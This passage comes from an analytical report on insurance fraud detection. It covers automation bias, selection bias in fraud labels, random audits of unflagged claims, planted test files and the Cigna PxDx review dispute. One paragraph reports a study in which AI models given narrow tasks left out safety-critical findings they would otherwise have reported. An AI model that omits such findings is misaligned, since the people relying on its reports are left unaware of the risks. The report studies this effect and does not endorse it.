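| No cancer, marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference is on the unmarked cancers. Six experienced readers re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was, to identify any that were probably undetectable. After the researchers removed six such cancers, readers with the software still got only 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers right, against 54 per cent for readers without it.

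The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results and could not assign readers at random, which weakens the comparison. In every row of the table, the first group was less likely to recall patients, including those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. Part of the gap may therefore come from a difference in how cautious the two groups of readers were. But the gap is 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and 9 for correctly marked ones, and a general difference between the groups would not obviously produce that difference in gaps.

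Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could mislead a reader. Some readers may have stopped searching too early. Others may have seen something ambiguous and taken the missing mark as reassurance that it was harmless, as the adjuster did with the odd receipt. The software's designers meant it to help readers find abnormalities, not to help them judge whether an abnormality was cancer.

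The readers had used the software in the earlier trial, where it missed about a third of cancers. In the new set it missed two thirds, and nobody told them. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five said its marks were more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. An insurer's staff could easily make the same mistake if fraud changed and their model began to miss more of it, since all they would notice is fewer interruptions.

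Half of the test cases had cancer, far more than in real screening, and readers may behave differently when they expect to find almost no cancer. But both groups saw the same cases, so the high proportion does not explain why one group did worse.

### Auditors with fraud checklists

Auditors, like adjusters, read documents that someone may have falsified. Many use a checklist of red flags for fraud to avoid overlooking anything, but several experiments have found that the checklist can make a suspicious company look safer.

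Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* describes an experiment that Pincus published in 1989. Auditors who used a questionnaire about signs of fraud gave a fraudulent company a lower risk rating than auditors who had no questionnaire. The questionnaire made no significant difference to the ratings of an honest company. Asare and Wright's *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools* (2004) reports that, among 69 auditors assessing a real fraud case from the US securities regulator, those with a standard checklist also rated the risk lower than those without one.

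Wood's own experiment suggests a possible reason. She gave 140 auditors, with about three years' experience on average, a case about a college textbook publisher. Some versions included facts irrelevant to fraud. Earlier studies had found that such facts lower auditors' assessments of fraud risk, because auditors compare the company with a mental picture of a typical fraud and count anything that does not match as a good sign. In Wood's experiment, these facts lowered the ratings more among auditors who had a list of red flags than among those who did not. The list probably encouraged this kind of matching, so that a harmless detail such as the company's holiday policy seemed like evidence of honesty.

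In these studies the auditors filled in the checklists themselves, whereas a fraud model gives the adjuster a result. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* reports an experiment closer to the adjuster's situation. Auditors who started from a low assessment of fraud risk were less sceptical during their later work than auditors who had no information about the risk. An adjuster who sees no flag starts from much the same low assessment. But these experiments measured risk ratings and scepticism, and an auditor who rates the risk too low might still find the fraud once the work begins.

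### Insurance staff

No published experiment appears to have measured how often claims handlers, underwriters or insurance fraud analysts miss a problem because a model did not flag it. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) evaluated an underwriting system on 500 cases, but discussed the risk of underwriters' over-reliance only among its limitations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested how readily people at the US military academy and members of the public follow wrong advice from an AI system. It could not detect omission errors because participants had no chance to correct anything before they received the advice.

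*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models given a narrow task left out safety-critical findings that they would otherwise have reported. The paper predicts, from older research on automation, that a clinician would not independently recover the missing finding. That seems plausible, but the experiment did not test clinicians.

The effect may also be smaller among experienced staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, or experts on tasks outside their jobs. The evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work. An adjuster with fifteen years' experience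 may well resist a bad recommendation better than a student in a simulator.

Those studies mostly concern recommendations, however, which an expert can disagree with. When a model raises no flag, the expert has to think of the problem unprompted. The mammogram readers were experts too, and the cases resembled their daily work. Insurance staff probably make omission errors for the same reasons as everyone else, but how many they make is unknown, and the figures from students and radiologists are not estimates of it.

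### Targets, defaults and explanations

Most of the experiments left out the pressures of a claims department. An adjuster who has to close 40 files in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each, and a phone call to a garage might take ten of them. If she is behind, the unflagged claims are the obvious place to save time.

TechSpot, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that employment in US claims adjusting fell 21 per cent between May 2025 and May 2026. The remaining adjusters may not have more claims each, because automation may have taken over as large a share of the claims. But the claims left to them are probably harder on average, which would leave less time for the ones that look easy.

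The screen's design also matters. If the system preselects "approve" for an unflagged claim, the adjuster needs a reason only to change it. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, tested a similar default on 111 junior auditors from several firms. The auditors read about a client and rated 19 risks, 14 of which had changed since the previous year. Some had a form that already contained the previous year's ratings and evidence, while others had a blank form and could look them up in a separate file.

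Without further guidance, auditors with the pre-filled form correctly changed 7.4 of the 14 ratings on average, and those with the blank form 9.8. On the five risks that had not changed, auditors with the pre-filled form got 4.6 right on average, and those with the blank form 3.1. By these averages, the pre-filled form would produce more correct ratings overall if fewer than about 62 per cent of the risks had changed. Very few unflagged claims are fraudulent, so a default of "approve" would almost certainly make the adjuster's decisions more accurate on average, but it could also cause her to miss most of the claims she was supposed to catch.

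Bonner and Majors consider three reasons why people keep a default. They may think their employer endorses it, want to save effort, or expect to regret wrongly changing it more than wrongly keeping it. The results supported the first two. The measures of regret had no significant effect, although the researchers doubt that these measures cleanly separated regret over acting from regret over not acting.

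Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Many claims systems would require more work than that. An adjuster can approve an unflagged claim by clicking a button, but to stop it she may have to choose a reason from a menu, write a note and explain to a supervisor what the model missed.

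The result would usually not justify her decision to stop a claim. If she notices a sign that is ten times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones, and the model has not already taken it into account, the chance of fraud rises from 0.83 per cent to nearly 8 per cent by the earlier figures. The sign is valuable, but twelve of every thirteen claims she stops because of it will be honest. Each of those means a delayed payment and perhaps a complaint against her. If she approves a fraudulent claim, she can say that the model passed it too.

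*The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026) describes the same imbalance among people who correct databases. When they are unsure about a correction, they may expect more blame for a wrong change than for leaving an error alone, so they change too little. Psychologists call this omission bias. It is easy to confuse with an omission error, which is a failure to notice a problem, but someone with omission bias may have noticed it.

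Staff may also doubt their own ability to judge the evidence. Rasmussen's *Why AI fraud tools could cause claim risks* cites a survey by the data company Verisk in which only 32 per cent of insurers felt very confident that they could detect images faked with AI. An adjuster who cannot tell a real photo of a dented door from a generated one has an understandable reason to leave the question to her insurer's software, though she may not know whether it examines photos.

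### Who was supposed to check

The adjuster often assumes that the model has checked the claim, while the people who run the model assume that the adjuster will check it, and both can have good reasons.

The fraud team may have built the model to find cases for the special investigations unit. The team knows that many frauds score below the threshold and that the model doesn't check receipts, but it sees no gap because checking receipts is the adjusters' job. The claims department has been told that every claim goes through fraud screening, so it plans its staffing around that, and its adjusters concentrate on cover and repair costs. An unflagged claim with a forged receipt can then be paid without any person or software having checked for forgery.

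An outside supplier adds another set of assumptions. The Actuary Magazine's *Addressing Insurance Fraud* (2022) notes that many insurers use models whose vendors will not allow them to be audited. Such an insurer may be unable to tell its adjusters what the model checked when it raised no flag, even if they ask. The article comes from Owl, which sells a more transparent alternative and so has an interest in making the problem sound common.

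Skitka's experiment provides some evidence that people hand over responsibility in this way. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to miss more of the unannounced events, with a correlation of 0.44. But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

A second experiment in the same report had 144 students fly either alone or in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the gauges and the map, although the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do. The pairs did no better than the students who flew alone, and the average was 1.85 missed events out of six. A second person helps only if they look, and each may look less because the other is there. An insurer that counts the model, the adjuster and a supervisor as three checks could have the same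 problem.

Formal responsibility may do little to change this. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable anyway checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues they expected but that never appeared. Similarly, an adjuster who sincerely says she looked at the receipt could be wrong.

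After a loss, it is hard to establish who failed to do what. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a single decision will rarely prove that someone relied too much on a system, because a bias normally becomes visible only over many decisions. The adjuster may have examined the claim properly and made an honest mistake. The fraud team can point to a manual which says that a missing flag is not a clearance. Because the log shows the approval under the adjuster's name, it would be easy to blame her alone, even though the whole department relied on the model.

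### When deferring is reasonable

An adjuster may be right to defer to a good model, because human judgement in insurance is less consistent than insurers tend to think. In 2015 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the same cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurer and asked what price they would charge. The typical difference between their prices was 55 per cent, according to The Actuary Magazine, while the company's executives had expected about 10 per cent.

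If that figure is the gap between two underwriters as a share of their average price, one might charge $725 for a policy and the other $1,275. The executives expected about $950 and $1,050. A customer's price therefore depended heavily on which underwriter opened the file, which is unfair to customers and expensive for the insurer. A model gives the same answer every time it receives the same data.

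The article also describes an adjuster who wrote in a disability claimant's file that the claimant was still eligible and that nobody should investigate him. A search of public data later found that the claimant had a YouTube channel with 140,000 subscribers and an online shop that made about $40,000 a month. Owl presents this as one of its most extreme cases, so it is not typical, but it shows that a colleague's note can falsely reassure people, just as a missing flag can.

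Deferring can improve results even when people do it for poor reasons. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes that users who accept everything an accurate system suggests may perform better, even though they are only complying and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The students with the flight aid did better overall for much the same reason. Alberdi and colleagues likewise accept that treating a missing mark as evidence may be rational, because their software put so many marks on healthy images that the absence of marks could be more informative than their presence.

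The mammogram figures can give a rough estimate of the trade-off, if adjusters reacted to a missing flag as those readers did to a missing mark. Among 10,000 unflagged claims at the earlier fraud rate, adjusters would miss about 21 more frauds but wrongly stop nearly 600 fewer honest claims. The insurer and its customers would be better off unless missing a fraud did more than about 29 times as much harm as wrongly stopping an honest claim. For small claims, the ratio might well be lower than that.

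The underwriter study supports a narrower conclusion than its headline number suggests, because it measured whether people agreed about prices and had no correct price to compare them with. A model that lacks the age of a roof, for example, will consistently charge every owner of an old roof too little. The study also did not test whether underwriters could find a concealed problem, which is the task left to a person when nothing is flagged. The article quotes an executive at the insurer Chubb who says that AI is "absolutely" more accurate than traditional manual processing of data. Even if he is right, that compares the model with a person working alone, and the insurer also needs to know what the two catch together.

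### How a better judge's mistakes get through

Take a model that catches 60 per cent of frauds and an adjuster who would catch 30 per cent of any group of frauds without help. The model is twice as good. If the adjuster reviews the unflagged claims independently, the share they catch together is

R + (1 − R) × d = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72 per cent,

where R is the model's capture rate and d is the share of the remaining frauds that the adjuster finds. If she approves whatever the model passes, d is zero and the total falls to 60 per cent. The model is still the better judge, and its 40 per cent of missed frauds now all get through. If her detection rate fell by the same proportion as the mammogram readers' did on unmarked cancers, the total would be about 65 per cent.

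The adjuster's contribution may be smaller than the formula suggests, because cases that are hard for a model can be hard for people too. Readers working without the software recalled 90 per cent of the cancers that it had marked correctly, but only 46 per cent of those it had left unmarked. In claims, how often the adjuster and the model miss the same cases should depend on whether the adjuster has evidence that the model lacks. An adjuster who sees only the model's inputs on a screen will probably add little, while one who inspects the damage, as in Fremtind's burglary case, can add more.

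Differences between adjusters' judgements are a disadvantage in pricing but can help detect fraud. A garage might submit ten forged invoices of a type the model cannot recognise. If ten adjusters each check one invoice, with an independent 30 per cent chance of spotting the forgery, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will spot it, which may lead the insurer to look at the rest. If all ten rely on the missing flag, every invoice passes because of the same mistake.

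Garages that learn which invoices pass can exploit such gaps too. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* makes a similar argument about company accounts. Auditors spend most of their time on the accounts they rate as risky, so a dishonest manager has a reason to falsify those rated safe. Undetected misstatements in those accounts could then be much more common than the ratings imply.

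## Why missed cases stay hidden, and how random checks find them

Suppose an adjuster approves one of those forged invoices because the model raised no flag. The insurer pays the garage, closes the claim and stores it with the honest ones. A year later, the data team retrains the fraud model on the stored claims. The forged invoice is now an example of an honest claim, so the new model will probably give the next forged invoice a low score too.

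An insurer can establish fraud only by investigating, and it mostly investigates claims that a model or rule has flagged, so fraudulent claims that aren't flagged are rarely labelled as fraud. This is a form of selection bias, because the insurer knows the true outcome only for claims that someone chose to investigate. Adjusters' referrals and tip-offs add a few other cases, but no adjuster sees the claims that go through straight-through processing.

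### How missed fraud becomes training data

Insurers and researchers normally treat uninvestigated claims as honest. Fremtind's 2.5 million uninvestigated claims counted as legitimate, and Óskarsdóttir and colleagues gave their model two categories, known fraud and everything else. Campo and Antonio use the same grouping for one of the outcomes in their simulated data. This is understandable because an insurer that investigates fewer than one claim in a hundred would otherwise have to train its model on only the small and unusual group it investigated.

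Óskarsdóttir and colleagues also trained a model to predict which claims the insurer had investigated, and it relied on partly different facts from their fraud model. When the models used only facts about the customer and the claim, a call to the police strongly predicted an investigation but had no significant link with fraud. Customers who had been at fault more often in the past five years were less likely to face an investigation, other things being equal, yet more likely to be among the known frauds. These effects are hard to interpret because the variables overlap, but they suggest that the insurer's investigators did not always pick the claims most likely to be fraudulent.

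Testing the model does not reveal the problem if the test uses the same labels. In the test by Óskarsdóttir and colleagues, the highest-scoring tenth of claims contained known fraud at 3.8 times the average rate. That is better than choosing at random, but it measures how well the model finds the kinds of fraud the insurer already finds.

In the earlier example, the insurer receives 100,000 claims and knows of 2,000 frauds, of which its model catches 60 per cent. Suppose garages start submitting a type of false invoice that the model cannot recognise. Nobody discovers that these invoices are false, and nothing else changes.

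| Undiscovered invoice frauds | Capture rate the insurer calculates | Actual capture rate | Actual false omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.8% |
| 500 | 60% | 48% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 40% | 1.9% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 30% | 2.9% |

The insurer's own figure stays at 60 per cent throughout. If the insurer learned of fraud only by investigating flagged claims, the figure would be 100 per cent, because the model would have flagged every fraud the insurer knew about.

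Doctors have studied the same problem since at least the 1980s under the name verification bias. A test for a disease can look more accurate than it is if only patients with suspicious results get the definitive examination. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites later work showing that evaluating a model only on patients with a known outcome can give a badly wrong estimate of how it will perform on everyone else.

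Unlike an insurer handling real claims, the designers of a simulation know who the fraudsters are, so they can avoid this problem. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery platform and gives AI agents access to its business records without telling them who is committing fraud. The software scores an agent's account bans by the fraud losses they prevent, including losses from fraud the platform never detected, minus the revenue lost from honest customers.

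Some businesses eventually learn about the fraud they miss. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes fraud in opening accounts, where a fraudster who gets an account will sooner or later misuse it. The business is instead unsure about the applicants it blocked, who never get the chance to show they are honest. An insurer that pays a false claim usually gets no later sign of the fraud, because the customer has the money and no reason to get in touch.

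### Correcting the bias with a second equation

Pinquet, Ayuso and Guillén (2007), in *Selection Bias and Auditing Policies for Insurance Claims*, tried to correct selection bias without random checks. The bias arises because insurers estimate fraud models on audited claims, which adjusters selected as suspicious, and then apply the models to all incoming claims.

Suppose 1,000 claims look identical in the data. Adjusters investigate 100 of them after hearing something odd on the phone, and 30 turn out to be fraudulent. Another 18 frauds are among the 900 that nobody investigates, so the true fraud rate is 4.8 per cent. A model trained only on the investigated claims would estimate the rate at 30 per cent, while one that also counts the other 900 as honest would estimate it at 3 per cent.

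Pinquet and colleagues worked with audited claims, so the error they expected was overestimation. Their correction, a bivariate probit model with censoring, estimates two equations together:

adjuster audits the claim if z′γ + u > 0

claim is fraudulent if x′β + e > 0, which the insurer learns only after an audit.

Here z and x are the recorded facts that matter for each outcome, and γ and β are their weights. u and e stand for everything that isn't recorded, such as an odd phone call. If adjusters are good at their job, u and e tend to be high on the same claims. The model estimates this correlation and uses it to work out how common fraud would be if the insurer audited claims regardless of u.

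The correction removed the expected overestimation, and its results were close to those from a random auditing strategy. But the results changed somewhat depending on which facts the equations included, a familiar weakness of such models. Ideally the data contain something that affects whether adjusters investigate but has no bearing on fraud, such as how busy the investigators were that week. Without it, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed statistical distribution of u and e.

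The result is also limited evidence about unflagged claims, because Pinquet and colleagues tested the correction on a sample of suspicious claims, which had already attracted some attention.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail with this kind of data even if it records everything the experts knew. If adjusters have always paid a certain type of claim, the insurer has no outcomes for that type, and reweighting other claims cannot supply them. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' consistency to fill some of the gaps. But for unflagged claims, that would mean trusting the routine approvals the insurer wants to check.

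### Drawing claims in proportion to their scores

Another approach is to change which claims the insurer investigates. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, compare the usual strategy, which always investigates the highest score, with one that draws claims at random in proportion to their scores:

p(x) = g(x′θ) / ∫ g(ξ′θ) p_X(dξ).

In this formula, x is the list of facts about a claim and θ is the model's current estimate of how much each fact matters. The function g turns the weighted facts into a probability of fraud. This probability is the claim's score, and it is the top of the fraction. The bottom is the average score of incoming claims. In a batch, a claim's chance of selection is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

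Suppose ten claims arrive and the insurer can investigate one. One claim scores 0.30 and the other nine score 0.02 each. The top claim has a 62.5 per cent chance of selection, and each of the others has about 4 per cent.

Revelas and colleagues simulated both strategies 50 times, with 1,000 investigations in each run. Each simulated claim had two characteristics, measured from 0 to 1, and both had a true weight of 1. The model's initial estimates of these weights were centred on 2 and 1, and it updated them after every investigation.

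The usual strategy always selected the same kind of claim for investigation, with both characteristics at their maximum. The results depended only on the sum of the two weights, and the estimates settled on wrong values. For example, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 add up to 2, as the true weights do, so they give the correct 88 per cent chance of fraud for the claims investigated. But for a claim with only the second characteristic at its maximum, they give 62 per cent when the true figure is 73. An insurer that compared this model with its investigations would find nothing wrong, however many it carried out.

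The random strategy investigated a variety of claims, and its estimates settled around the true weights.

Revelas and colleagues call a strategy consistent if its estimates eventually reach the truth. They prove that a strategy is consistent whenever the true weights can be recovered from the investigated claims. They conjecture that enough variety among those claims guarantees consistency, but leave a proof for the random strategy to future work. They used no real claims. A proper test would need claims that an insurer had chosen at random and fully investigated, and few insurers have such claims.

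The simulated claims also differ from an insurer's. In the main simulation, every claim had at least a 50 per cent chance of being fraudulent. A second simulation included claims with a chance close to zero, and the random strategy learned to estimate those chances correctly too. It did better there than Thompson sampling, a common method that sorts claims into groups, draws a plausible fraud rate for each group and investigates the group with the highest draw. Thompson sampling rarely checked groups with low estimated fraud rates, so it was slow to learn about them. But the random strategy had the advantage of starting with the correct formula for how fraud varies with a claim's characteristics, and it had to learn only one weight. An insurer's formula may not fit a new kind of fraud.

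An insurer that used this strategy for every investigation would find far fewer frauds. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example can investigate 4,000 claims. Unflagged claims account for 800 of the 2,000 expected frauds, so about 1,600 of the investigations would go to them. If those claims all had similar scores, the insurer would find about 13 frauds among them and miss about 480 that it would have found among the flagged claims. Most insurers would do better to investigate the flagged claims as before and pay for a separate, smaller random sample.

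### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged files

Life insurers already check for missed cases with random holdouts and post-issue audits. For claims, an insurer could draw a random sample each month from all the files that passed without a flag, including those the model never scored. A reviewer who had no part in the original decision would see the documents and photos, but not the score or the first adjuster's conclusion. The insurer would mix in some flagged claims so that the reviewer couldn't assume every file was unflagged.

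The reviewer should be able to phone the garage or order an inspection, and should also recalculate the payment to catch errors unrelated to fraud.

A clean sample is less reassuring than it sounds. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, gives a formula for the smallest sample that can justify automatic approval when it contains no fraud:

n = log δ / log(1 − (α − ρ)).

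The company chooses α, the highest share of fraud it will accept among automatic approvals, and δ, the risk of being wrong that it will accept. The allowance ρ covers any change in fraud since the audits. With α at 1 per cent, δ at 5 per cent and no allowance, the company needs to audit 299 files.

If an insurer reviews 300 unflagged files and finds no fraud, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, which is higher than the 0.83 per cent in the example. At 0.83 per cent, a sample of 300 would contain no fraud about 8 per cent of the time.

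This assumes that reviewers recognise every fraud they see. If they recognise 30 per cent, they would find no fraud in 300 files almost half the time, and that result would be compatible with a fraud rate of up to about 3.3 per cent.

To estimate the rate instead of just setting an upper limit, the insurer needs many more files. For a margin of 0.3 percentage points either way at 95 per cent confidence, the usual formula gives

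n = 1.96² × 0.0083 × 0.9917 / 0.003² ≈ 3,500.

On average, those files contain 29 frauds. Reviewers who recognise 30 per cent of them would find about 9, and an insurer that didn't adjust for the ones they missed would report a false omission rate of 0.26 per cent. Dividing by 0.3 corrects the estimate to about 0.86 per cent, but with only 9 frauds found, the margin of error is wider than planned. By chance alone, the estimate could fall anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6 per cent.

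At $50 per quick review, the sample costs $175,000. If each fraud found saves $3,000, the insurer gets back about $27,000. It should treat the remaining $148,000 or so as the cost of measuring its false omission rate, much like the cost of auditing its accounts. At this scale, the checks do little to deter fraud.

The insurer can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling large claims more heavily. It might review one in ten unflagged claims above $10,000 and one in forty of the rest, then count each large claim ten times and each smaller one forty times when it calculates the overall rate. Deng's results for one set of card payments suggest why size matters. Among automatically approved payments, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the number of payments.

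Sampled files can also improve the next model, because they are the only unflagged claims whose labels come from a review. Each of the 3,500 files represents about 27 unflagged claims, so the data team can give it that weight in training and leave out the unflagged claims that nobody checked. The nine frauds are too few for a model to learn much from, but they may be enough for an experienced investigator to recognize the kinds of fraud the model misses.

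Audits also take up the staff time that automation was meant to save. Deng simulated random audits on online payments and counted all the cases that people had to review, including those that the company lacked the evidence to automate. At an audit rate of 5 per cent, people reviewed 27 per cent of all cases. At 10 per cent, that share fell to 23 per cent because the extra evidence justified more automatic approvals, but at 30 per cent it rose to 38 per cent. Every simulated audit revealed the payment's recorded outcome. Insurance reviewers would often remain unsure, so an insurer would need more audits to reach the same confidence.

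### Testing reviewers with planted cases

The estimate of 0.86 per cent assumes that reviewers recognise 30 per cent of frauds. If they recognised 20 per cent, the same 9 finds would imply a false omission rate of 1.3 per cent, and if they recognised 40 per cent, about 0.6 per cent.

An insurer can measure the detection rate by planting files it knows to be fraudulent among the real ones. It could take proven frauds from earlier years, change the names and dates, and remove anything that reveals how the case ended. With about 80 planted files, it could measure a detection rate of 30 per cent to within 10 percentage points.

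The insurer could also measure how often its staff make omission errors by planting cases in the ordinary queue, where adjusters see them as unflagged claims. Giving the same cases to some randomly chosen adjusters without any information from the model would show how much the missing flag contributes to those errors.

Insurers appear not to have published any results from planted cases, and the method has some weaknesses. If an adjuster wants to speak to the garage named in a planted claim, someone has to pose as the garage or the test has to stop. The insurer also has to block payment and keep the file out of its accounts and training data. If staff see too many planted cases, they may become more alert than usual, and the test will then overstate how well they normally detect such cases.

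A harder problem is that the insurer can plant test cases only for types of fraud it knows about. If reviewers recognised 30 per cent of old staged collisions but only 5 per cent of a new kind of forged invoice, the planted cases would give too high a detection rate, and the insurer would underestimate the fraud it is missing.

It seems fair to tell staff that some cases are planted without saying which ones. If a manager uses the results to discipline individual reviewers, they will probably stop more claims, including honest ones, so the insurer should also count how many honest files each reviewer questions.

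### When fraud changes

A sample's results apply only to the claims the insurer drew it from. If fraudsters find a new method in October, a reassuring result from the spring doesn't cover it.

Deng proves that past audits cannot guarantee anything about current risk unless the insurer assumes a limit on how fast fraud can change. The allowance ρ expresses that assumption. If the insurer accepts a fraud rate of 1 per cent but thinks the rate may have risen by half a percentage point since the audits, it needs 598 clean files instead of 299. If the rate could have risen by a full percentage point, no number of old files is enough.

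In Deng's online payment data, the choice of allowance greatly affected how much the company could automate. It could automate 84 per cent of decisions if it assumed no change, but only 5 per cent if it allowed the risk to grow each day by 2.5 per cent of the accepted limit. The company cannot tell from the data which assumption is right, so it has to choose one and defend it.

Pooling several years of results makes the sample larger but can hide a recent change. Holt and Shubert (2024), in *Confusing the Matrix*, show this with invented life insurance audit data. In their example, results are steady for three years and much worse in the fourth, but combining all four years almost hides the decline. They advise dividing the results wherever the programme changed, such as after a new model or sales partner, even though this makes each sample smaller. For claims, the insurer should at least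 separate results from before and after each retraining of the model.

Smaller parts of the sample give weaker evidence, however. With 3,500 reviews a year, the insurer checks about 290 files a month and finds fewer than one fraud on average. If a new scheme tripled the fraud rate among unflagged claims, reviewers would find about two a month. Finding two in one month could easily be luck, so the insurer might need several months to be confident that the rate had changed.

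Random checks can be slow to reveal a new kind of fraud, so the insurer should treat even one unfamiliar case as a lead. If a reviewer finds a forged invoice, the insurer should search for others from the same garage or with the same layout. This search may uncover fifty frauds where the random sample contained one, but the insurer should leave the additional cases out of its estimated fraud rate because the search isn't random.

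### The burden on honest customers

Of the 3,500 sampled customers, about 3,470 are honest. A review of documents already on file need not affect them. A phone call or a request for the original receipt takes up their time, and an inspection before payment delays their payment. If reviewers wrongly suspect 2 per cent of the honest customers, the insurer will question about 70 innocent people about fraud while finding 9 who committed it.

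Paying claims before reviewing them avoids most of the delay. But by the time of the review, the garage may have repaired the car, and the insurer may struggle to recover the money. A reasonable compromise is to pay small claims at once and review them on paper, but inspect a few larger ones before paying. Reviewers will recognise fewer frauds on paper than in inspections, so the insurer has to estimate a separate detection rate for paper reviews.

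Random selection spreads the burden of checks evenly, because a customer's neighbourhood or past claims don't affect the chance of selection unless the insurer deliberately samples some types of claim more heavily. The insurer can also use the sample to check whether the model misses fraud more often in one group of customers than in another, though with 9 finds in total it would need several years of results to learn much.

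### Using a second model as the auditor

A second model could check all 96,000 unflagged claims for much less than people would charge to review 3,500. It adds less if it misses the same frauds as the first model.

Suppose the second model also catches 60 per cent of all frauds. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it will catch 480 of the 800 frauds that the first one missed. If the data team trained both models on the same labels, which marked those 800 frauds as honest claims, the second model might catch only 100 of them.

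An insurer that compares the frauds caught by two models could easily underestimate how many both miss. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An insurer could do the same with two models. Suppose there are 2,000 frauds and each model catches 1,200. If both catch the same 720, the estimated total is 1,200 × 1,200 / 720 = 2,000, which is correct. If the models share a blind spot and both catch the same 1,100, the estimate is only 1,309. The insurer would conclude that its first model catches 92 per cent of all fraud, when it actually catches 60 per cent.

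A second model from a different supplier, or of a newer type, does not necessarily catch what the first one missed. A language model that audits a claim from the first system's summary will miss whatever the summary left out. A second model is more useful if it has different evidence, such as photos the first one never examined, or if it looks for unusual claims without using the old fraud labels. It can also help people choose extra files to review, as long as they also review a separate random sample. That sample has to include claims that both models passed, because their agreement doesn't show whether a claim involves a fraud that neither can recognise.

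## What makes a human review independent

People can miss the same frauds as the model. To stop a forged invoice that the model passed, a reviewer needs evidence that it is forged, has to notice that evidence, and then has to hold the payment. Her detection rate is therefore a product of three shares:

d = e × n × s.

Here e is the share of missed frauds that the evidence available to her would reveal, n is the chance that she notices that evidence, and s is the chance that she then stops the payment. If these are 70, 60 and 70 per cent, d is 29 per cent, close to the 30 per cent assumed in the earlier examples. If any of the three is near zero, the review catches almost no fraud.

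### Review in name only

Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check bills for certain tests and treatments. If the diagnosis code on the bill is on Cigna's list for that test or treatment, the software pays the claim. If not, it sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 that these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials.

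The software had already marked these claims for denial, so the doctors were agreeing with a flag. But an insurer could approve unflagged claims the same way. At 1.2 seconds each, one employee could approve the 96,000 unflagged claims from the earlier example in 32 hours.

Former Cigna employees said the company's doctors signed denials without opening the patient's file. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test, calling it medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read the records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter cited the records, so a reviewer can apparently consult a file and still repeat the first doctor's mistake.

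Cigna disputes much of this account. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, the software automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna (2023) presented the process as a way to pay clinicians faster. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says it sends a physician no more than 50 claims at a time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over the system, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

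Cigna (2025) also denies in court that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether the software counts as one has little bearing on whether the doctors reviewed the claims. A doctor who compares two codes with a policy repeats the comparison that the software has just made. She could catch a software fault, but she could not tell from the codes when they fail to describe a patient's circumstances.

No doctor sees the 94 per cent of claims that the software pays. If that share also applied in early 2022, and the 300,000 denials were the other 6 per cent, the software paid about 4.7 million claims in those two months. Cigna had also paid many such claims without review before PxDx, because a traditional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, whereas PxDx made it cheap to deny small claims.

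Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors complied with the health plans because they were the ones using the algorithm. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He let some plaintiffs proceed with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, but dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits.

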